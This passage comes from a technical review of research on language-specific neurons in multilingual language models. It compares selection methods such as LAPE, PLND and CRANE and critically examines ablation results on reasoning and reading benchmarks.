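Most Type-1 neurons are only weakly tied to a language, so they are not language neurons in the usual sense. Tezuka and Inoue measured language-specificity with the correlation ratio, the share of the variation in a neuron's value that depends on whether the sentence is in the target language. They treat 0.1 as the threshold for a correlation and 0.25 as moderately strong. For the Type-1 neurons of LLaMA3-8B, the ratio was 0.03 for Dutch and Italian, 0.05 for Korean and 0.16 for Japanese. In a separate count, between 9% (Italian) and 20% (Japanese) of these neurons were above 0.25. The two sets of figures are slightly inconsistent, because the count implies an average of at least 0.04 for Dutch and Italian, but both support the same conclusion.

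The sets of Type-1 neurons for different languages also overlap heavily. Of the 1,000 Type-1 neurons for Dutch, about 860 are also Type-1 neurons for Italian and about 560 for Japanese. Silencing the Japanese set disturbed the model's Dutch states about as much as silencing the Dutch set did.

Type-2 neurons are closer to what other researchers call language neurons, with correlation ratios between 0.16 and 0.25, and up to 0.76 for the ten highest-scoring ones. Tezuka and Inoue think it highly likely that some of the language neurons in earlier papers are Type-2 neurons, but they report no MKQA or MMLU-ProX scores with Type-2 neurons silenced. Their samples of free writing suggest that a model with these neurons silenced can sometimes still do the task, but in the wrong language. When asked in Japanese for an email apologising for a missed deadline, LLaMA3-8B wrote a suitable email in English.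 Aya answered a Japanese question about climate change sensibly in Chinese. In many other cases, LLaMA3-8B wrote gibberish.

So most of the neurons whose removal lowered test scores were not specific to a language, and the experiment did not separately measure task ability with the language-specific ones removed. The result shows that a small set of neurons that help a model take in text can be essential to its performance, but it is much weaker evidence about the neurons that LAPE would pick.

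### Neurons specific to one language

Tran and colleagues did use LAPE, on Llama 3.1 Instruct models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They computed the scores from Wikipedia articles, not reasoning problems, so only the ablation tests whether the neurons play a role in reasoning. In the smaller model they found 6,650 language-specific neurons, of which only 148 were specific to English. Their control was a random set of 500 neurons per language. They describe these sets as equal in size to the language sets, but that can't be true for English.

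Tran and colleagues used MGSM and XCOPA, a common-sense test on causes and effects. The prompt told the model to simulate several experts who each reason step by step in their own language, compare their work and agree on an answer. The researchers zeroed one language's neurons during generation and had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rate how logically sound the reasoning in each language was. The 27.4% in their abstract is the fall in rated soundness for Japanese, not in accuracy. The table shows both for the 8-billion-parameter model, with soundness as a percentage change and accuracy in points.

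| Test | Neurons silenced | Soundness, same language | Soundness, other languages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | English | +0.9 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| MGSM | Spanish | +1.3 | +8.2 | −5.3 |
| MGSM | French | −24.1 | −10.0 | −7.3 |
| MGSM | Japanese | −27.4 | +1.2 | −7.6 |
| MGSM | Chinese | −2.5 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| XCOPA | Chinese | −11.3 | −3.6 | −5.3 |
| XCOPA | Vietnamese | −15.3 | −6.3 | −0.3 |
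| XCOPA | Indonesian | −5.7 | −2.0 | −2.6 |

Across both models and both tests, soundness fell by an average of 8.3% in the language whose neurons were removed and 1.6% in the others. The same-language result was worse in 14 of 16 comparisons. On MGSM, removing random neurons changed the smaller model's accuracy by about one point in English and 0.2 points or less in the other languages. This is evidence that language neurons matter for more than fluent prose, because a model can get a number right without writing well.

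The accuracy losses are modest, though. The largest, from 46.8% to 39.2% in Japanese, amounts to 19 problems out of 250, and in the 70-billion-parameter model no loss exceeded 2.5 points. Rated soundness and accuracy also sometimes fell by very different amounts. Silencing the larger model's Vietnamese neurons cut rated soundness by 22.6% but accuracy by only 1.1 points. The model may still have reasoned well but written in worse Vietnamese, which the rater marked down. Alternatively, the simulated experts in other languages may have corrected the answer, since the prompt encouraged them to confer.

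Tran and colleagues argue that these neurons don't serve understanding. They translated the internal state at each layer into the nearest word. For non-English questions, the words were mostly non-English in the first layers and increasingly English in the middle ones. They conclude that the model has understood the question by the middle layers, so silencing language neurons there must affect reasoning. I don't think that follows.

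English words in the middle layers show that some translation has taken place by then, but the model may still be processing the input. At every step, it also has to process the reasoning it has already written in Japanese, with the neurons still silenced.

Research on attention heads gives some independent support to the idea of language-specific reasoning. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B two-step questions, such as naming the capital of Rod Laver's home country (Australia, then Canberra). They kept only questions where the model could answer each step separately in the same language. They found one pool of heads that all five languages share, and further pools for individual languages that barely overlap. Ablating the shared pool hurt predictions of the right answer 39 to 89 times as much as ablating random heads, and they report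 that ablating the language-specific pools also did substantial damage.

The small overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kim and colleagues first set aside the shared heads and then took the top 4% of the rest for each language. Two random picks of 4% would also overlap very little. Their selection score adds a head's importance on the first step to its importance on the full question, then subtracts its importance on the second step. A head that is equally important for all three, perhaps only because the model uses it to read Korean, still gets a positive score.

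### Bad reasoning or a misread question

The lower scores could also come from misread questions rather than bad reasoning. This explanation fits Tezuka and Inoue's results particularly well, because they say Type-1 neurons deliver the question to the layers that reason about it. Those layers could be intact but have received the wrong input. Le and Li report a similar case, in which silencing Vietnamese neurons chosen by their own method cut accuracy on the Vietnamese part of Belebele from 37.2% to 22.3%. Belebele is a reading test, so this drop could also come from misreading. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that silencing neurons for general linguistic skill reduced performance by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains.

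Misreading a question can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when no neurons have been removed. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems in ten languages, then repeated the test with a correct English translation at the start of the model's working. On the easiest set, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili and from 69.9% to 87.7% in Telugu. In Japanese, which the model reads much better, it rose from 85.3% to 91.5%.

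They divide each language's shortfall against the best language into three parts. The gain from the translation counts as understanding, the gain from taking the answer from the working instead of the final reply counts as generation, and the rest counts as reasoning. For Swahili, the shortfall is 67 points, of which their formula assigns about 59 to understanding, 2 to generation and 6 to reasoning.

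The same method could separate the two explanations in an ablated model. With the Japanese neurons silenced, a researcher would ask a question in Japanese and supply its English translation. If accuracy stayed low, misreading couldn't be the whole problem. Misreading would be the natural explanation if accuracy recovered, but the model would probably have reasoned in English and so avoided any neurons it needs for reasoning in Japanese. The test would therefore have to supply the translation and still make the model work in Japanese. Recovery under those conditions would be strong evidence against Tran and colleagues' view, and continued failure would be evidence against the misreading explanation.

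Continued failure could come from trouble writing Japanese. Asking for only a number or an option letter would reduce that problem, but it would also prevent the model from working through a hard question in writing. Researchers could also silence the neurons only while the model reads the question, or only while it writes. Neither Tezuka and Inoue nor Tran and colleagues ran any of these tests, so their results show that performance can depend on language-related neurons, but not that those neurons do the reasoning.

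## The view that it depends on where the neurons sit

Silencing a neuron that helps a model read Japanese can lower its mathematics score, and so can silencing one that helps it add. If models read, reason and write in different layers, a neuron's position may help researchers tell the two cases apart. Silencing a language's neurons near the input should mainly hurt performance on questions in that language, while silencing neurons in the middle layers could damage reasoning. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues proposed an account of this kind at NeurIPS 2024, and several later papers build on it.

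### Three stages

They first mapped the internal state at each layer to the nearest words in the model's vocabulary, as Tran and colleagues later did. A language-detection program then sorted the words into English and non-English. For non-English questions, the words were mostly non-English in the first and last layers and mostly English in the middle.

This led them to propose a version of the three-stage account that Tezuka and Inoue later started from, in which English is the shared form in the middle stage. They called the three groups of layers "understanding", "task-solving" and "generation".

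Earlier research on English had linked attention to reasoning and feed-forward blocks to stored facts. In Mistral, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that the number of active language neurons fell in the attention of the middle layers but held steady in the feed-forward blocks. They concluded that, in the task-solving layers, the model reasons in English through attention and retrieves knowledge in many languages through the feed-forward blocks.

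### How PLND scores a neuron

To test this account they needed language neurons from both components, which PLND provides. Its score, the change in a layer's output without the neuron, is simple to calculate for a feed-forward neuron, because silencing one removes exactly $\alpha_i v_i$. For one token, the score is therefore

$$\text{Imp}_i = \lVert \alpha_i v_i \rVert = |\alpha_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert$$

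A neuron with a value of −0.5 and a vector of length 3 scores 1.5. The sign doesn't affect the score, so PLND, unlike LAPE, can pick neurons that work through negative values. One pass through the model gives every $\alpha_i$, so PLND can score the neurons in parallel.

Attention is harder. It compares a query vector for each token with a key vector for each token it can draw on, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Let $Q$ and $K$ hold these vectors as rows. Silencing column $k$ of the query matrix removes one product, $\Delta_k = Q_{:,k}K_{:,k}^\top$, from the comparison, and PLND measures how far the weights move:

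$$\text{Imp}_k \approx \left\lVert \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top - \Delta_k}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \right\rVert_2$$

This score is only a proxy for the change in the layer's output. If the attention weights shift between two tokens that carry almost the same information, the score can be high even when the output barely changes. The attention and feed-forward scores also have different units, so the number of neurons found in one component is a poor guide to the number in the other.

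### What each cut did

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested Vicuna and Mistral, which each have 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They treated Vicuna's first eight layers as understanding layers and its last two as generation layers. For Mistral, they used the first six and the last three. The task-solving layers in between make up about 70% of each model.

Silencing a language's neurons in all layers, around 0.13% of the total, cut the models' scores in that language to almost zero on XLSum, a test in which the model summarises an article in one sentence. The scores use ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's word sequences match those of a reference summary. The average for French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.21 in Mistral, while silencing random neurons made almost no difference. A good summary in English would also score near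 zero against a Chinese reference, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report that the models no longer produced meaningful text.

The collapse doesn't show which layers matter. Silencing only the neurons in the generation layers lowered the averages to 25.7 and 24.3. This result only weakly supports a separate generation stage, because most of the damage must come from losing neurons in other layers or in many layers at once.

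XQuAD, which tests finding answers in a paragraph, gives better evidence for an understanding stage. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and "others" is the average for German, Chinese and Spanish.

| Neurons silenced | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Language neurons, understanding layers | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
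| Language neurons, task-solving layers | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Language neurons, generation layers | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Random neurons, understanding layers | 57.8 | 53.9 | 58.1 | 55.5 |

Removing neurons from the understanding layers lowers scores by more than seven points in languages other than English and by about one point in English. In Vicuna, removing neurons from the task-solving layers lowers scores in every language, as the account predicts. In Mistral, doing so lowers scores in the other languages by more than twice as many points as in English, so the neurons in those layers still seem to be partly language-specific.

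The next table gives the changes in reasoning scores on MGSM, in points. The intact Vicuna scores 20.4% in English and averages 13.1% across German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The intact Mistral scores 46.0% in English and averages 26.3% across the same five languages.

| Neurons silenced | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language neurons, task-solving layers | −13.2 | −9.8 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
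| Language neurons, understanding and generation layers | −2.3 | −4.9 | −2.0 | −8.2 |
| Language neurons, everywhere but middle attention | −1.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −8.0 |
| Random neurons, task-solving layers | −2.0 | −1.0 | −6.8 | −2.3 |
| Random neurons, middle attention | −0.4 | −1.8 | −5.2 | −2.9 |
| Random neurons, all layers | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 | +0.5 |

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on a difference in the English results. Mistral's English score holds steady when they leave attention in the middle layers intact, but falls by 7.8 points when they silence the language neurons throughout the task-solving layers. Scores in the other languages fall by about eight points either way, so in Mistral the evidence for a separate reasoning stage comes almost entirely from English.

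The evidence that this reasoning happens in attention is weaker. Sparing the middle feed-forward neurons as well changes Mistral's English score by only 2.2 points, or five or six problems out of 250. On MGSM, they never silenced the language neurons in middle attention alone. They did so only on X-CSQA, their knowledge test, where scores fell in English and the other languages.

### Whose neurons were missing

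The English scores are easy to misread because Zhao, Zhang and colleagues appear never to have tested English with the English neurons removed, only with the German, French, Chinese, Spanish or Russian ones removed. The appendices have two columns of detailed results for each of these other languages, one for English and one for the language itself, and the English scores in the main results match the averages of the English columns.

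Silencing Mistral's Chinese neurons everywhere except in middle-layer attention lowered its arithmetic score from 31.6% to 18.8% in Chinese but barely changed it in English, from 46.0% to 46.4%. Those neurons were therefore not essential to mathematics in general, but they may have helped the model either to read Chinese or to reason in Chinese.

In a control in the same appendices, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the damage came from neurons that Chinese and the other languages share with English. They repeated the cut outside middle attention but spared those neurons, and the other languages still lost 6.1 points, compared with 8.0 when the shared neurons were also cut.

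They report no such control for the task-solving layers, where it matters most. PLND doesn't compare languages, so if all languages share the middle layers, many of the "Chinese" neurons it finds there will be ones the model also needs for English, and silencing them will hurt English. The large English losses would then be evidence that languages share the middle layers, but not that neurons specific to Chinese do any reasoning there.

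### Location and luck

Removing random neurons from Mistral's task-solving layers lowered its English score by 6.8 points. Removing the language neurons there lowered it by only one point more, a difference of two or three problems. Most of the English loss seems to come from which layers lose neurons and to have little to do with language.

After subtracting the losses from silencing random neurons, the drop is 1.0 point in English and 5.6 in the other languages. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues expect this pattern from the outer layers, where language neurons serve their own language, and not from a middle stage that every language depends on. The French neurons are an exception, because silencing them in the task-solving layers lowered the French score by only 1.2 points, about the same as silencing random neurons (0.8), and lowered the English score by 5.2.

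Vicuna gives the opposite result. Deactivating random neurons in its task-solving layers lowered its English score by 2.0 points, and deactivating language neurons lowered it by 13.2, so location alone explains little of the loss. The remaining 11.2 points could still reflect the neurons' general importance, as in Tezuka and Inoue's experiment. A fairer control would deactivate middle-layer neurons with equally high scores that don't belong to the language in question.

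The random result for Mistral is puzzling. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues say they silenced the same number of neurons in every setting. A random draw from all 32 layers would put about 72% of those neurons in the task-solving layers, yet it lowered the English score by only 0.8 points. Moving the remaining 28% into those layers seems unlikely to raise the loss to 6.8 points. The English score after each kind of random cut is the same in every language's results, which suggests that each kind was run only once, so an unlucky draw may account for part of the 6.8 points. Repeating the random draws would show how much. The current Mistral results provide no clear evidence that language neurons in the middle layers matter more to English than random ones do.

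The choice of layer boundaries also makes part of the XQuAD result circular. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tried three sizes for the understanding stage and three for the generation stage on the Chinese part of XQuAD, looking for the sizes that hurt Chinese most and English least, and Chinese is one of the three languages in the reported average. But the pattern doesn't depend on Chinese. Without it, the average loss from cuts in the understanding layers is still about 6.4 points in both models, while English loses between one and two points in the same runs.

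The location of the boundary is much less certain. In Vicuna, silencing neurons in the first six layers lowered the Chinese score by 0.4 points, while silencing them in the first eight lowered it by 10.6. This sharp drop suggests that a few neurons in layers seven and eight matter a great deal, and other models may not have such layers.

### English, or what the languages share

Later work has mostly kept the idea that languages share more in the middle of a model than at the ends, but researchers still disagree about whether the shared part is English. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* described the middle layers as language-independent in 2024. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues themselves found that Chinese, not English, dominated the middle layers of Chinese Llama, a model with extra training on Chinese.

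Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, defend the English reading. They used steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal state to change what it writes, and found that vectors derived from English steered non-English sentences better than vectors derived from the sentences' own language. Of the models they tested, Gemma was the most English-centred and Aya the least. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examined layers where a correct answer had already appeared but in the wrong language. That language was most often English in both Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, though less often in Aya 23.

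Neither result requires the model to translate the question into English. Martins and Dunn describe a rival view in which languages share a space of concepts that is biased towards English because the training text was mostly English. The internal state for "cat" would then be closest to the English word even when the model goes from French to the concept and back to French. Decoding that state into its nearest word would give the English word on both views.

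Yiran Zhao, the first author of the 2024 paper, has since moved towards the language-neutral view. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, used parallel neuron detection on 20 models and compared neurons that mattered in all six languages tested ("shared") with those that mattered in a given language but not in all six ("exclusive"). For each language they divided the rise in perplexity per silenced neuron for the two groups:

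$$\text{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta\text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{shared}} / |N_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta\text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} / |N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}|}$$

Neurons shared across languages and neurons exclusive to one language were about equally important in older models such as LLaMA-1. In Qwen2.5, silencing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than silencing the exclusive ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that newer models have developed a small, language-independent core for abstract thought.

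A thousandfold rise in perplexity, which is only 6.9 nats of added loss, doesn't show that the removed neurons do anything like reasoning, because removing any neurons that all text depends on would cause a huge rise. The main results also don't separate neurons by layer, so they can't show that the core sits in the middle layers.

A more direct test of whether the middle layers work in English would be to silence neurons that serve English but not Chinese in the task-solving layers, then ask questions in Chinese. The model's Chinese score should fall nearly as far as its English one if it solves Chinese problems in English, but should be largely unaffected if those layers are language-neutral. The 2024 experiments removed only the other languages' neurons, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

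### The stages in newer models

LAPE neurons are concentrated in the first and last layers, which fits the three stages well. But *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found language neurons mainly in the later layers of three newer models, Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, divide the last stage in two because the number of language-specific neurons peaks there and then declines. In the middle layers they found few neurons specific to one language or to several, and many that were active in all ten languages. They also silenced language neurons and tested performance on MGSM, but they counted an answer as correct only if it was in the right language, so their accuracy figures depend on both reasoning and choice of language.

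Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative later test, in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for over 40% of its use, after adjusting for the amount of text in each of ten languages. They then stopped the router from picking a language's exclusive experts in the first five layers, five middle layers or the last five layers. The table shows MGSM results in per cent for five of the eight languages.

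| Language | Accuracy, intact | Early experts blocked | Middle experts blocked | Late experts blocked | Fidelity, intact | Fidelity, late experts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 |

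The French and German results are the clearest evidence in this line of work that a model can lose control of its output language and still reason. When the late French experts were blocked, the model almost stopped answering in French but solved slightly more problems. Zhao, Guo and colleagues saw a similar loss of control over output language when they removed the language subspace from upper layers.

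Swahili doesn't fit this pattern. Blocking its late experts left fidelity almost intact but removed more than half of its accuracy, so late layers do more than choose the output language. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives smaller losses from blocking late experts, with Bengali at 76.4% and Swahili at 30.4%. The early experts didn't affect only their own language, since blocking the Bengali ones lowered Swahili accuracy by 20.4 points.

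The small losses in the middle layers are harder to interpret. Exclusive experts are rarest there, so Chen, Cai and colleagues blocked fewer experts in those layers than in the layers at either end. They also compared the results with blocking other languages' experts, but not with blocking random ones. Blocking an expert is also gentler than zeroing a neuron, because the router picks another expert instead.

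Their result still helps to explain the large losses in Vicuna's task-solving layers. PLND can select neurons that are needed for every language, while the 40% rule selects only experts that one language dominates, so the two rules could select almost entirely different units in the middle of a model. If the units that languages share matter most there, removing PLND's selection could cause a large loss even though removing the 40% rule's selection causes a small one.

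## Whether the chosen neurons are ones the model needs

A model's exam scores may hold steady after a researcher silences its French neurons because the exam doesn't depend on anything specific to French, or because those neurons did little for French or anything else. LAPE can't rule out the second explanation because it measures only selectivity, and a model can carry a signal without using it much. Researchers using other selection rules have found neurons whose loss does more damage, sometimes to several languages at once.

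### Selective units in image classifiers

Researchers had much the same argument about image classifiers in 2018. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* scored each unit by comparing its average activity for its favourite class of image, $\mu_{max}$, with its average for all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

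The selectivity score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The researchers then silenced units and recorded how much the network's error rose. In a small network that read handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise in error, with a correlation of 0.095. In networks that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing the more selective units tended to raise the error less.

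*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected to measuring damage by average accuracy. Removing a unit that responds only to dogs could severely impair recognition of dogs but barely change average accuracy over hundreds of classes. When the researchers measured accuracy on specific classes instead, a unit's selectivity predicted its importance reasonably well.

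French neurons can likewise be essential for French and irrelevant to an English exam, which is roughly what the separation view predicts. But a test of whether a model can still reason after losing French must first show that the model got worse at French.

### What silencing LAPE neurons did

Tang and colleagues showed in 2024 that zeroing one language's LAPE neurons in LLaMA-2 7B raised perplexity mainly in that language. The three other selection methods they tried gave less clear patterns.

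Tang and colleagues also had LLaMA-2 70B answer open-ended questions in six languages. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of the answers, from 1 to 10. The last column averages the five runs in which they silenced another language's neurons.

| Language of the question | Intact | Random neurons silenced | Own neurons silenced | Another language's neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.60 |
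| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.63 |

Silencing a language's own LAPE neurons lowered its rating by 1.4 points on average, while silencing random neurons lowered it by almost nothing, so the LAPE neurons mattered for writing. They weren't exclusive to one language, because silencing another language's neurons still lowered the rating by 0.6 points. For example, silencing the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating to 2.57, almost as far as silencing the French neurons did.

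One of their examples suggests that a model can keep the content of an answer while losing control of its form. They asked the model in simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Everest. After they silenced its simplified Chinese neurons, the model still wrote as a climber on Everest, but in traditional characters mixed with English.

These ratings leave out English, the language for which LAPE finds the fewest neurons. It found only 836 English neurons among the roughly 23,000 language neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model, and about 95 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Tang and colleagues speculate that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer neurons specific to it. LAPE may also be missing many of the neurons that matter for English.

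### Choosing neurons by their relevance

Le and Li designed CRANE to find neurons that contribute to a model's output, however active they are. It starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the credit for an output among the neurons that produced it. In the simplest version, a neuron that contributed $z_i$ to a result with relevance $R$ receives

$$R_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}\,R$$

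Suppose the model gives its chosen word a score of 10, and three neurons contributed 6, 3 and 1 to that score. These contributions are the neurons' relevance. The method then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons in the previous layer, and repeats this back to the input, keeping the total at 10 in every layer. CRANE uses an extension of this method that also passes relevance through attention.

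Adding up a neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text gives one number per text. Le and Li collect these numbers over many texts in each language and calculate their kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of values is dominated by a few extreme ones:

$$\text{kurtosis}(R_n) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R_n - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $R_n$ is the relevance of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. If it had a relevance of 10 on half the texts, its kurtosis would be 1, the lowest possible value. CRANE normalises the scores within each layer and searches for neurons with a high score in the target language and low scores in the others.

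This ranking is an odd way to find neurons the model needs. A neuron that helped equally with every Vietnamese text would get a low score. Kurtosis also ignores scale, so dividing all of a neuron's relevance values by a thousand leaves its score unchanged. LAPE has a similar weakness, but it requires a minimum level of activity, whereas Le and Li describe no minimum for relevance. They use the ranking only to find candidates, and use ablation to test whether the model needs them.

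### What the two methods removed

Le and Li silenced English, Chinese and Vietnamese neurons in LLaMA-2 7B and gave the model one multiple-choice test per language, with four options per question. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 25%.

| Neurons silenced | MMLU (English) | C-Eval (Chinese) | Belebele (Vietnamese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
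| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, control for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Random, control for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Random, control for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Removing LAPE's English neurons did not change the MMLU score, while removing random neurons lowered it by 3.3 points. Removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese score, and removing its Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score by only 0.6 points. Since the LAPE removals did little damage to the target languages on these tests, they can't show whether knowledge or other abilities survive the loss of a language.

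The comparison with random neurons is less secure. Le and Li write that every method silenced the same number of neurons, but they don't give the number. If they used a set as small as the 95 or so English neurons that Tang and colleagues found in this model, a random set of that size would be unlikely to lower the score by 3.3 points unless it included a very important neuron. The random set may therefore have been larger. If the sizes did match, the difference could come from the layers, since random neurons are mostly nearer the middle than LAPE ones. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a gap of 3.3 points is too large to be noise in the test itself, but Le and Li give no error bars to show how much the result depends on which random neurons were chosen.

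Neurons chosen by their activity can matter. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, chose neurons by how much of their activity came from each language and found large effects.

CRANE's English and Vietnamese sets clearly contained neurons that the model needed. Removing the English set lowered the MMLU score by 11.0 points, more than three times the drop from its random control, but it also lowered scores by 9.1 points in Vietnamese and 6.7 in Chinese. Removing the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, about half the drop from its random control and less than the drops in English (2.1) and Vietnamese (3.8). The Chinese results don't fit the consistent pattern that Le and Li describe, in which scores fall most in the target language.

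### A metric that rewards general damage

To summarise these results, Le and Li introduce a metric called LangSpec-F1. It combines two quantities, which they call precision and recall. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the drop in the target language's score, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ the largest drop in any other language, and $S_\ell$ the target language's score before ablation. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

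$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \Delta_{\text{other}}}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell}$$

$$\text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

CRANE's Vietnamese set lowered Belebele by 14.9 points, MMLU by 10.6 and C-Eval by 6.5. Its precision is therefore 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58, its recall is 14.9 / 37.2 = 0.40, and its LangSpec-F1 is 0.47, the highest of any set in these tests.

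But removing this set also harms other abilities. The intact model scored 20.8 points above guessing on MMLU, and removing the "Vietnamese" neurons erased about half of that margin. It also erased two-thirds of the margin on C-Eval. Removing random neurons lowered the MMLU score by only 0.9 points, so most of the damage to English came from the neurons that CRANE selected.

LangSpec-F1 can be high even when an ablation leaves the model guessing on all three tests. Such an ablation would lower MMLU by 20.8 points, Belebele by 12.2 and C-Eval by 9.7. If it were labelled an English ablation, its precision would be 0.63, its recall 0.45 and its LangSpec-F1 0.53, which is higher than any CRANE set scored on these tests. English would appear to be the most affected language only because the model's MMLU score started furthest above chance.

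The choice of tests adds to the problem because Belebele tests reading, whereas MMLU and C-Eval mostly test knowledge. If CRANE's Vietnamese set contained neurons that help the model read passages in any language, Belebele scores would probably fall furthest for that reason alone. Belebele has versions in over 100 languages, so Le and Li could have used it for all three languages. They also tested only the 2023 LLaMA-2 family. Vietnamese made up 0.08% of its training data and Chinese 0.13%, which helps to explain why its scores are so close to guessing even before any neurons are removed.

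LLaMA-2 7B Chat, a version of the model trained further as an assistant, provides better evidence that some of these neurons are specific to Vietnamese. Le and Li silenced the same neurons in it. Silencing the Vietnamese set lowered the Belebele score from 40.7% to 28.7%, but MMLU only from 47.2% to 44.3% and C-Eval only from 34.9% to 32.8%. GPT-4o's ratings of the model's writing fell from 7.0 to 4.9 in Vietnamese and from 6.8 to 5.5 in Chinese, but hardly changed in English (8.0 to 7.9).

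In the chat model, removing the neurons eliminated most of the measurable ability in Vietnamese but left English mostly intact. There was no random control for this model, but a general loss of ability would have shown up in English. LangSpec-F1 is lower for this model, at 0.43, even though the damage was much more selective. Precision rose from 0.58 to 0.80, but recall fell from 0.40 to 0.30 because the drop in Vietnamese was smaller.

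The English set behaved very differently in the chat model. Removing it lowered the rating for Vietnamese writing by 3.8 points and the rating for English by only 2.0. This is probably because Vietnamese depends on neurons the model acquired mainly from English text. If so, the name "English neurons" describes where CRANE found them more accurately than it describes what they do.

### Neurons that belong to several languages

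*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026, allows a neuron to belong to a group of languages. For each neuron, it compares the full spread of activation values in each pair of languages. If $p^k(v)$ describes how often the neuron takes the value $v$ in language $k$, the overlap between languages $k$ and $k'$ is

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p^k(v),\, p^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

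The overlap is 1 when the two spreads are identical and 0 when they have no values in common. The method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a threshold (0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B), the method assigns the neuron to the smaller group. For example, if a neuron's values are mostly between 1 and 2 on Chinese and Japanese text and below 0 on everything else, the method labels it a Chinese-Japanese neuron. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* calls neurons assigned to more than one language multi-language neurons and those assigned to only one single-language neurons.

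The researchers compared their single-language neurons with LAPE's in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing each neuron's value with its average over the other languages. The table shows how many points of accuracy each language lost when they did this to its own neurons. Their tests did not include a Vietnamese or Indonesian version of MGSM.

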